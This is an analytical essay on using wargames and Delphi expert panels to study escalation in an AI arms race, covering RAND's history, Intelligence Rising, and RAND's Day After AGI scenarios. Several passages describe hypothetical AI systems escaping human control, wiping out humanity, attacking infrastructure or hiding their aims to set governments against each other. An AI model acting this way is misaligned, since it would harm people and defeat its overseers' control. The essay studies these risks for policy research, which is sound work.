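# Wargames and expert panels as methods for studying escalation in an AI arms race

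## Escalation in an AI race, and two ways to study it

In an AI arms race, states and AI companies compete to build the most capable systems first and to gain military or political advantage from them. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and in an AI race it can range from faster development through espionage and sabotage to armed attack. To study how this might happen, researchers mainly use wargames and expert elicitation. In a wargame, people make decisions in assigned roles and then face the consequences of their own and others' moves. In expert elicitation, researchers use a structured procedure to collect experts' judgements. One example is the Delphi panel, whose members answer anonymously over two or more rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

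### The actors and their moves

Most of this work focuses on the United States, China and their leading AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent the two governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The companies need separate roles because they hold the models and employ the researchers, although a government can fund them, regulate them or take them over. The race is usually to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, although studies define it differently.

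The mildest escalation is to go faster, for instance by spending less time on safety tests. Secrecy often follows: a company stops publishing, or a government hides how far its programme has come. A rival that has fallen behind may try to steal model weights, the numbers from training that make up the working model. Copying them gives the rival the model without paying to train it. Sabotage goes further because it aims to slow the other side down, for instance by using a cyberattack to corrupt a training run. A government may also nationalise its AI companies. This harms nobody abroad, but a rival could easily read it as mobilisation. More severe steps are attacks on the supply of advanced chips or on the data centres that house them, and finally war. Actors need not take these steps in order.

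Several of the moves are ambiguous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views about where the danger lies. Sarah Kreps thinks it lies in a long period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem, because rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Karl Mueller lists concealment among the ways to protect an AGI project from attack, but if Kreps is right, concealment also adds to the danger by leaving the rival guessing for longer. Mueller also notes that some attacks are hard to attribute. Everyone would notice a large missile strike,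 but the victim of a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination may not know whom to punish, which weakens the threat of retaliation.

Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first, then depends largely on what leaders believe. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI will not give a state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, partly because nobody could test such an attack in the real world and partly because the defender can use decoys and keep its systems off the network. He may well be right about the technology, but a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain that ability next year could still decide that waiting is worse than striking now. An engineering analysis of what AGI can do will not settle whether a frightened cabinet would act on such a belief, so researchers put questions of this kind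 to wargame players and experts.

### Why nobody can count past cases

An insurer can estimate how often houses burn down because houses burn down every day. Some of the lower steps in an AI race have similar precedents, such as hackers stealing trade secrets and governments restricting chip exports. The upper steps, such as going to war to stop another state from reaching AGI, have no precedent.

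A count of zero attacks provides very little information about the risk of one. Suppose ten years of racing pass without an armed attack, and the chance of an attack is the same each year and independent of earlier years. Even if that chance were as high as 26 per cent, ten quiet years would still occur about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). A peaceful decade therefore cannot rule out, by the usual statistical standard, an annual risk of one in four. Assuming a constant chance is also generous, since the technology the actors are competing over changes from year to year.

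Researchers who study nuclear war have a similar problem. Scouras's *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* describes four ways to assess its likelihood: historical case studies, expert elicitation, probabilistic risk assessment and complex systems theory. For an AI race, historical case studies can offer little except analogies. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks the path to a disaster into steps and combines their probabilities, but where records are missing, those probabilities usually come from experts. But *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, warns that expert forecasting is especially hard when the event has no precedent.

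### The parts of a wargame

Wargame designers first decide which governments and companies appear, who plays them, and what each player knows and wants at the start. In a free-play game, participants play every main role, including the rival's, and choose their own moves. In a 1.5-sided game, they play only one side, and the designers fix the rival's moves in advance. The designers also write a scenario, which gives the date, the state of the technology and the event that forces a decision, such as an intelligence report that the other side is six months ahead.

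Play then proceeds in turns, each of which may represent months or years. During a turn, the teams confer, bargain with one another and submit their moves. Suppose the Chinese team orders an intrusion into an American company's servers to copy its newest model, while the American team improves its security. In adjudication, a facilitator, a rule or a die roll determines the results of the moves, such as whether the theft succeeds and whether the Americans notice it. The outcome becomes the starting position for the next turn, so the American team may have to respond to a theft it only partly understands. After the last turn, the players step out of their roles and explain their decisions in a debrief. The whole game may take an afternoon. Researchers call a discussion-based game of this length a tabletop exercise.

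Adjudication needs particular scrutiny because it can change how a wargame ends. A facilitator who thinks that data centres are badly guarded will let thefts succeed. The victims will then retaliate, and the game may end in a conflict caused partly by the facilitator's opinion of data-centre security. Rolling dice prevents the facilitator from favouring an outcome, but someone still has to choose the odds. A game produces one sequence of decisions, with the players' reasons for them, which is not enough to estimate a probability.

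### The parts of a Delphi panel

A Delphi study starts with selecting a panel, and it is far from obvious who the experts on AI escalation are. A machine-learning researcher, a scholar of Chinese politics and a retired general each know a different part of the problem. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* reports that panels range from a handful of people to a hundred or more, and that outsiders often need proprietary information to give a useful answer. That information is difficult to obtain in a race where competitors may use secrecy as a strategy.

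The panellists answer separately and in private because, as *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) reports, research on committees had found that the member who talks most tends to sway the group, and that this influence has no significant correlation with competence. Dalkey, who helped to develop the method at RAND, compared questionnaires with structured discussion, using ten graduate students and twenty almanac-type factual questions. The questionnaire groups did at least as well as the discussion groups. He concluded that the discussion groups would have done better to use the median of their members' first private guesses than the consensus they reached. An experiment with ten students is weak evidence for this, though the result went against what he had expected.

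The experts then receive feedback and can revise their estimates. For example, nine experts might put the chance that a government will sabotage a rival's data centre within five years at 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 70 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 10 per cent. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, runs from 5 to 20 per cent. The organisers send both figures to everyone, invite revisions and ask the four experts outside the range for their reasons. The expert at 70 per cent might write that sabotage is easy to deny, and the one at 1 per cent that no government would risk the retaliation. The organisers circulate these arguments without names, collect counter-arguments and ask for new estimates. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires.

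The study ends with a summary, normally the last round's median and the spread around it. The panellists don't have to agree, and Dalkey regarded a remaining spread of opinion as the normal outcome. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists what readers need to know to judge such a summary: the criterion that made someone an expert, the size of the panel, how many members dropped out between rounds, a stopping rule that the organisers fixed in advance, and the statistic they used to decide that the panel had reached consensus. Even a study that reports all this supports a claim about "*expert consensus* and nothing stronger".

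In principle, the technique suits questions about escalation reasonably well. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* suggests that a company could use it before deploying a model to estimate how likely the release is to provoke particular actions by competitors, and researchers at MIT have since run a Delphi study. But a panel lacks interaction between adversaries. Its members estimate what a government would do after a theft without having to make the next move against a rival team.

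### A common origin at RAND

Both methods took shape at the RAND Corporation, which became an independent institute in 1948 and mainly advised the US Air Force. They also share a founder of sorts in the mathematician Olaf Helmer. According to *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, a heise online article on RAND's early years, Helmer persuaded the head of RAND's mathematics department that research on conflict needed social scientists, and Hans Speier then came to lead them. Speier's division had spent five years developing "political gaming", a procedure for studying foreign affairs, when Goldhamer and Speier (1959) described it in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*. RAND continued to run political-military crisis games in the 1960s. Goldhamer and Speier saw their games as a way to educate the players, test a strategy before it was tried in practice, and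 find problems for further research, but they did not list prediction among the uses.

Helmer meanwhile worked on the questionnaires. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the Delphi method to experiments in the early 1950s, in which logicians and mathematicians at RAND tried to measure how well groups of experts predict. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the first Delphi experiment to appear in print, which dates from this period and concerned nuclear war. According to heise online, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki type the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four of the experts were economists; the others were a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first anonymous answers ran from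 50 bombs to 5,000, so the highest was a hundred times the lowest. By the last round the highest was a little over twice the lowest, with answers from 167 to 360 (an earlier passage in the same article gives the upper figure as 367).

RAND kept the report secret for ten years. The Air Force, which flew the long-range bombers, welcomed it, but the Navy did not. Dalkey valued the experts' explanations of their answers rather than the number. The explanations revealed how the experts thought a bombing campaign worked, which gave RAND the outline of a formal model that others later filled in.

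### Internal and external validity

The bombing study had no comparison group, so we can't tell why the spread of the experts' estimates narrowed from a hundredfold to twofold. The experts may have learned from one another's arguments, felt some pressure to move towards the group even though it was anonymous, or just thought again.

Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the factor it varied caused the difference it observed. A later RAND experiment, reported by Dalkey, shows how a control group can help establish it. A group of 23 people answered twenty almanac questions, received the usual feedback, and answered again. A control group of 11 people also answered twice but saw no feedback, not even their own earlier answers. On all but two questions the control group converged about as much as the feedback group, and its second answers were as accurate. So much of the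 convergence that an observer would have credited to feedback came from rethinking the question. Feedback did have some effect. The second-round interquartile range fell inside the first-round range on every question in the feedback group, but on only thirteen of the twenty in the control group.

A wargame can have the same weakness. One group of players might have a hotline to the rival and keep the peace, while another has none and goes to war. The hotline may have caused the difference, or the second group may have had a more aggressive president. To find out, researchers need to run many games that differ only in whether players have a hotline, and assign players to them at random.

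External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for real leaders in real crises. A student playing the American president might order a strike on a foreign data centre, knowing that the strike will have no real consequences. A real president would have generals and lawyers in the room and might have to answer for the dead, so the student's order is weak evidence of what a president would do, however carefully the researchers ran the game. Improving one kind of validity can weaken the other. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) records that critics in the early dispute over crisis games objected that nobody could replicate a free-form game, while games with rigid rules kept players from exploring options the designers had not foreseen.

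The corresponding worry about expert panels is that the answer they agree on may not be true. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) argued that the accuracy of Delphi forecasts is suspect unless the questions are tied to outcomes that others can verify independently. He also suspected that much of the apparent consensus came from group suggestion, and he concluded that institutions should drop the method until experiments had validated it. That conclusion looks too harsh for almanac questions, on which, by Dalkey's account, the median moved towards the true answer more often than not. It is harder to dismiss when a panel is asked how many bombs would destroy a country, or how likely one government is to attack another's data centres.

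## Role-play games in which all sides act freely

In a free-play game, participants choose the moves on both sides, so one side's precaution can become the other side's reason to attack. The best-documented game of this kind about an AI race is Intelligence Rising. Shahar Avin conceived it at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) after taking part in a three-person role-play about AI futures on a visit to Oxford in 2017. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a short history of the game, notes that the role-play "did not end well". For its first two years the game had almost no rules. Players could represent a wide range of powerful actors, and an expert facilitator improvised the consequences of their actions.

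In 2019 the designers spent five days in Oxford turning this into a structured game with fixed teams, scores and dice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they kept the number of teams small because, in the early games, a team with no advanced AI research of its own and no legal power over anyone else's had little to do and rarely changed the outcome.

### One turn of Intelligence Rising

The structured game normally has four teams: the United States, China and a technology company from each country. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the rules, the companies are Alphabet and Tencent. Most teams have two or three members. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, plus a stock of AI talent (researchers it can put to work). The teams share a global stability score, which starts at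 7 out of 10. A game has four to six turns, each of which represents two years and takes about half an hour to play.

Suppose the second turn is starting and Alphabet has just published a general language model, which puts it in the lead. The teams first talk among themselves and with each other. Then each team chooses two policy actions. An action can be anything the players can describe, from a treaty to a naval blockade, but at least one of the two must be public. China might publicly fund university posts to attract researchers and secretly order an intrusion into Alphabet's servers. An American team that uses one action to try to win the next election, as American teams sometimes do, has only one left for everything else it wants to achieve in two years.

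Each team also assigns its talent to research. The options form a technology tree, a chart showing which advances make others possible. The online version has two lanes, one for systems that handle language and model the world and another for those that learn by reward in increasingly complex environments. Advances raise a team's scores. In the slides, a general language model adds a point of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Some applications also have harmful side effects, which the designers call "concerns", and global stability falls if nobody deals with them. Safety research draws on the same pool of talent as everything else.

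No team sees the others' choices before committing to its own. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, rolling several six-sided dice for an action and counting each 5 or 6 as a success. If China's intrusion gets three dice and needs one success, it works about 70 per cent of the time (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70), compared with a third of the time with a single die. Because players can attempt almost anything, the facilitator has to judge on the spot how hard the intrusion is, what the hackers find and whether anyone notices. The facilitator tells the whole table about the public moves but tells China privately how the theft went, so Alphabet may start the third turn without knowing that it has lost its lead.

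A team can win by keeping one of its four scores at least three points above the next highest for a full turn. It can also win by safely deploying radically transformative AI, the top level of the technology tree. In the game, this is either AGI, meaning an agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of AI systems with no single agent in charge. The deploying team rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe, and everyone loses if it isn't. Everyone also loses if global stability reaches zero.

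### How the 43 games became findings

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk, and had 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people. Seven games were for university courses, seven for think tanks or NGOs, six for student groups, six for non-academic training courses and four for AI companies. Governments are not a listed type of client, though three games are listed as "other". Twenty-one games took place in the UK, seven in the US, one in Singapore and none in China, and eight were entirely online.

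Most groups included people who knew the field. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen more than half were training to do so. Such players know which moves are plausible, but many also arrived already thinking of AI as a dangerous race. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their behaviour came from the situation in the game rather than from what they had read beforehand.

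The records of the games are incomplete. After each game, the facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing its early, middle, late and final stages and rating eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. They did so for only 17 of the 43 games. Facilitators also wrote reports for clients on about a quarter of the games. At least about fifteen games therefore have neither a form nor a report, and the only evidence for those is what a facilitator remembered, in some cases years later.

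To turn this into findings, Alexander Saeri, the only author of the paper who had not facilitated a game, gave each facilitator the forms from the games they had run. The three facilitators agreed on three questions, including which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and each listed answers separately. Saeri then led a session in which they grouped the answers on a shared virtual board and named the groups together. Writing the lists separately resembles the private first round of a Delphi panel, but the three colleagues grouped the answers in open discussion, without a Delphi panel's anonymity.

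Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the problem this creates. The three facilitators had designed the game, adjudicated the moves, supplied the evidence and helped write the paper. They had also swapped lessons throughout the four years, so their agreement isn't that of three independent observers. Most of their findings come with phrases like "in most games" or "in quite a few games", which can't be turned into rates. The findings are better read as a list of things that can happen when informed people play this particular game.

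### Theft, blocs and attacks by the side that is behind

Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in all the games. Early in a game, teams hack one another to spy or to sabotage research, and some bribe a rival's employees. Later, thefts can decide the game. The facilitators found it surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The bloc with the better hackers could then steal the other's work in the last turn, so that the race had two leaders instead of one. Both might deploy their systems, each with a separate roll for safety, and everyone loses if either system fails. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe (an illustrative figure), the chance that both were safe would be 64 per cent.

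Free-play games are most useful for findings like this. A security official does not need to know how often the sequence occurred in the games to take it seriously and ask whether a real company could lose its lead this way. The facilitators also noticed that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because military build-ups happen in public, while teams can often build up cyber power in secret. That fits Sarah Kreps's worry about states guessing at each other's capabilities.

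Blocs form along national lines, often without any prompting. The Chinese government and its technology company are separate teams, but their players tend to sit at the same table and plan their actions together. American companies keep more distance from their government. They want favourable regulation or other benefits in return for cooperating, and they act without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies do. Towards the end of a game, governments often try to nationalise their companies or set up partnerships with them. Full nationalisation is more common in China, partly because of how the games are adjudicated. When an American team tries it, the facilitator can require an extra dice roll to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. The assumption that nationalisation is harder in the United States is reasonable, but building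 it into the rules means the games can't count as independent evidence for it.

The most worrying pattern is that, in quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. Some attacks were cyber operations, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. Leaders that neglected safety sometimes provoked an attack, but the facilitators also frequently saw a state start a war against a leader with strong safety work, because the attacker feared that the winner's values and dominance would become permanent. The facilitators say the games have made them significantly more concerned about a military conflict over AI. They also now think the two blocs need an agreement guaranteeing each other's autonomy before anyone deploys radically transformative AI.

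The rules make such attacks more attractive. The game ends once the leader deploys safely, and the runner-up then loses, so the runner-up has no reason to save its forces for later. A real government would expect to exist the following year and would have to consider retaliation. It is hard to say how much of the fighting comes from this end-of-game effect. But a government that believed a rival's AGI would end its independence would be in much the same position as the player, even if it was wrong.

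Taiwan comes up often because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. In around a third of the more recent games, China's need for computing power was the leading factor in its actions toward Taiwan, which led to an invasion and the capture of the chip factories. This set the American companies back considerably. Disruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI progress without stopping it, and they made the world less stable. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris, with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China within about an hour. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Plenty of analysts would agree, but the link came from the moderator's adjudication and did not depend on what the people playing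 China thought of the ban.

Agreements to slow down, or to develop the technology jointly, are rare and fragile. Teams often start negotiating only when somebody is close to deployment, and under that time pressure they usually fail to find terms that satisfy both states. If they sign an agreement, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or try to cheat, and makes cheating harder if the parties have put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheats. Asking privately probably makes players more likely to consider cheating, though real governments would consider it without being asked. The best outcomes came in games where the players recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and then agreed on strict verification.

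American elections can also break an agreement. The game holds one every two turns, and the facilitator decides it with a dice roll that accounts for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted existing commitments, though how much depended on how the players portrayed the new president. Players also found it hard to switch from one party to the other. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, published in March 2025, quotes Gruetzemacher saying that the race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States".

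Global stability typically falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The designers built some of this decline into the game, since unless governments act early, companies race ahead and create concerns that governments must then address. The slow response came from the players, as teams representing governments were often still working on misinformation or data governance while the companies were pursuing radically transformative AI.

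### No team delayed deployment

In almost every game, at least one team argued for AI safety, and companies in particular spent a lot of time telling governments how important it was. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ready to deploy radically transformative AI chose to delay because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team this choice in almost all the games. In the Paris game, one team also deployed a powerful model in 2027 without being sure that it was safe, and in the facilitator's story the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

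Zero out of 43 sounds conclusive, so it is worth working out how much it rules out. Let *p* be the chance that a deploying team delays, and suppose for the moment that every game offered the choice and that the games were independent. The chance of seeing no delays in 43 games is (1 − *p*)⁴³. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 0.067

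The games would then be compatible with a true rate of delay anywhere from zero to about 7 per cent.

The games were not independent, because those with the same facilitator shared that person's way of describing the danger, setting the odds and offering the choice. Statisticians correct for this clustering with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of games in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between games in the same cluster. Dividing 43 games equally among three facilitators gives *m* ≈ 14.3. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is about 3.7, so the 43 games carry as much information as about 12 independent ones (43/3.7), and the upper bound rises to about 23 per cent.

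The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the bound depends heavily on it. A correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of about 15 per cent, while 0.5 gives about 41 per cent. Dividing the games equally among the facilitators is also a simplification, since Avin facilitated 20 games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, and ten of the 43 had more than one facilitator. Because the three had designed the game together and kept exchanging lessons, one could even treat all 43 games as a single cluster. With a correlation of 0.2, they would then be equivalent to fewer than five independent games, and the bound would be about 48 per cent.

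The missing offers make less difference. If "almost all" means 40 games, the bound for independent games rises from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent, and the bound for three clusters stays at about 23 per cent. The missing records could matter more. Counting only the 17 games with forms, and assuming every form recorded the decision, would give a bound of about 16 per cent even for independent games. However, a facilitator would probably remember a team that refused to deploy, because a refusal would have been so unusual.

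So delaying at the last moment was uncommon in these games, but the count isn't enough to conclude that it almost never happens, even among similar players with the same rules. Some teams did pause AI development earlier, before anyone had reached AGI or comprehensive AI services, to allow time to check that the systems were safe. The facilitators say that such pauses often prevented a catastrophe, although they think pausing is perhaps less realistic.

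Nobody waited at the end of the game. For a player who only wants to win, deploying gives some chance of victory, however small, while waiting may give the rival time to deploy first. With few turns left, the player may not get another opportunity. A catastrophe in the game also has no consequences for the player outside it, and some people would probably deploy just to see how the story ends. These incentives make deployment more likely than it would be in reality.

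The choice of players may bias the results in the opposite direction. Many of them already knew the arguments about AI risk, and some worked on the problem. If such people still deploy, one might expect less worried people to do so at least as readily. But the players might also have been acting out the reckless company executive they expected in an AI race. Games with different winning conditions, and with players who had not thought much about AI risk, would help separate these explanations.

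CSER lists three purposes for Intelligence Rising. The first is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, and the last is to study how players think about such situations. The designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would take the possibility of rapid change more seriously, though they later found the faster pace surprisingly accurate. As TIME points out, the view that very powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous is "baked into the game's rules". Gruetzemacher told the magazine he hoped players would leave with a more visceral sense of how quickly things can go wrong. That is a legitimate aim for a training exercise, but it means the facilitator can count a disastrous ending as a success.

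### Other free-play designs

RAND returned to gaming with a study of deterrence and "thinking machines" in 2020, before governments had paid much attention to the current race for AGI. Its players commanded forces that included autonomous weapons and could decide how much freedom to give those weapons. Some changed those settings to signal resolve. The speed of the machines also led to escalation that the players had not intended. In Intelligence Rising, AI is mainly a prize that the teams compete for, and the fighting starts because somebody is about to win it. In the RAND game, the danger came from weapons already in use that could act faster than the people responsible for them. A state could therefore avoid a race to AGI and still face this danger in an ordinary military crisis.

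Tsunami, a more recent game, covers the period after deployment, which Intelligence Rising mostly leaves out. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes it as a way to explore how national leaders might make decisions while AGI spreads through their societies, amid economic, military and cultural pressures. Intelligence Rising normally stops soon after the first deployment, with a dice roll and a closing story, so it can't show much about whether a country with AGI would share it, use it against a rival or struggle to absorb it at home. These questions also matter for escalation before deployment. When the runner-up in Intelligence Rising attacks, it does so because it fears what the winner will do next, and that fear is easier to judge if somebody has played out the years that follow. RAND presents lessons about both how nations might behave and how to design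 such games, which suits an exploratory project better than predictions would.

In tabletop exercises run by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, a participant can play the AI systems. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the facilitator and the dice decide whether an advanced system is safe, and the system does not act before that. A person playing an AI can bargain with a government, hide its aims or encourage one side to distrust the other, so the exercise can include forms of escalation that a dice roll would never produce. The drawback is that nobody knows how a very advanced AI would behave. A participant who has read a lot about deceptive AI may well play a deceptive one, and the other players will then learn mainly about that participant's expectations.

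Officials have run similar exercises in private. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began an interagency planning process in 2022 to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Representatives of the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do, and played the two sets of moves against each other under different circumstances. They were much closer to the real decisions than most participants in published games, who are students and researchers. But the details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

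## Exercises in which officials respond to a scripted AI crisis

RAND also runs a shorter kind of exercise, a series called "Day After AGI", on its Infinite Potential platform. Players act as a committee of senior US officials, hear a briefing about an AI crisis and advise the President on how to respond. They face no opposing players, and even in scenarios about China, the designers write China's moves in advance.

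RAND used the "Day After" format long before applying it to AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes exercises that took national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry through an imaginary attack on information systems during a regional military crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, say the format suits AGI because they doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, and expect it to make much of its policy in response to crises. The exercises are meant to find out what officials in such a crisis would wish they had prepared.

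### Two hours as the President's advisers

A session takes two hours, has ten to sixteen players and requires no preparation. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The others usually play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in emergencies. Someone playing the Treasury Secretary, for example, represents the Treasury's interests but does not have to imitate any real secretary.

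The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume the world is otherwise much like today's. In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss options drafted by their fictional staff and agree on what to recommend. In the second turn, they get another briefing, usually with worse news. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first decisions.

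Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs and list the judgements on which the players' decisions depended, the capabilities they wanted and the response plans ("playbooks") they wished somebody had written. Rich Girven of RAND says the goal of the exercises is preparedness rather than prediction. Because the sessions are short, RAND can hold many of them. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

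### Two Moonshots: accelerate, obstruct or negotiate

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about the race itself. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims to have crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

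Players had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the company's claim, and estimate how much time they had. That estimate depended on what they thought AGI was. A player who thinks it means software that can do most office work may expect years of gradual adjustment, while one who expects it to improve itself rapidly may think the government has weeks.

Players made many proposals to help American companies go faster. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed much more about China, which Predd and colleagues attribute partly to differing beliefs about first-mover advantage, the idea that whoever reaches AGI first gains a lead that others cannot close. Players who believed in it wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could only carry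 out by bypassing its normal procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China less stable.

Players also disagreed about safety. Those who thought the threat to humanity mattered less than the threat of falling behind recommended accelerating American progress or countering China's. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

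RAND's mathematical model of the race rests on the same trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. A small disagreement can reverse the recommendation, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a crash programme raises the chance that the United States gets to AGI first by 20 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by 2 points. If coming first is worth 100 units and a catastrophe means a loss of 500, the programme has an expected gain of 20 units and an expected loss of 10, so it looks worthwhile. If the added risk of catastrophe is 5 points, the expected loss rises to 25 and the programme looks like a mistake. It also looks like a mistake if the added risk stays at 2 points but coming first is worth only 40 units because rivals would soon catch up, which reduces the expected gain to 8.

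A player can also believe that AGI gives a lasting lead and that rushing to build it is very dangerous. Obstructing China may then seem attractive, because it could protect the American lead without requiring American companies to hurry. Whether it would depends on how China responds, which the exercise cannot test. The same is true of the 20-point gain in the example, which could disappear if China responded to an American crash programme by speeding up its own.

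The players brought these beliefs with them, so the exercises cannot show that the beliefs caused the recommendations. A player who already wanted to confront China might have used first-mover advantage to justify it. The disagreement still matters because expecting a decisive lead may itself be dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race driven by this expectation poses serious risks to American security. It proposes making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

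### When nobody knows who attacked

Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times, begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Unlike in Two Moonshots, where the players know who their rival is, the first briefing does not identify the attacker, so the players have to work out what they would do about each suspect.

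The officials said they would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they would want a broad coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI (a system outside anyone's control), they would need China's cooperation quickly to lock down networks. Mobilising against China while asking for its help would be very difficult, so attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) largely determines whether the crisis becomes a confrontation with China.

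Some precautions made sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them to respond more aggressively. This pressure makes it harder to wait for better evidence, even though acting against the wrong suspect could be disastrous.

In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now taking over factories. Players in all four runs said they needed international cooperation, including with China, and that a back channel to Beijing set up before the crisis would help. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos.

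Another scenario, Cyber Surprise, gives players a reason to strike early. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report on six sessions, American intelligence agencies start to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. China has a new AI system that finds and repairs software flaws at unprecedented speed. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers disruptions just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive. Many players argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it disappeared, and several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". Some suggested intelligence operations to acquire the model.

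This is a clear example of poor crisis stability, since players thought they would lose the ability to act if they waited. China's first move in the scenario, repairing its own software, is defensive, but it threatens an advantage that the United States has come to rely on.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell domestic protest from foreign influence, and to decide who was responsible in time for a response to be useful. They also thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. A government in that position could easily do too little against a foreign attack,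 or treat its own protesters as foreign agents.

The question of when to retaliate also arises outside cyber conflict. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which an AI-designed virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The thresholds for escalation and deterrence were among the main issues for the 119 participants.

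### What a government can learn about itself

The exercises are most convincing when they expose gaps in a government's own preparations. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down the riskiest robots and vehicles, but they did not know which systems were most vulnerable and questioned whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the many companies involved. After the exercise, an official can check whether anyone has a list of these systems and the legal authority to switch them off, without having to predict China's behaviour.

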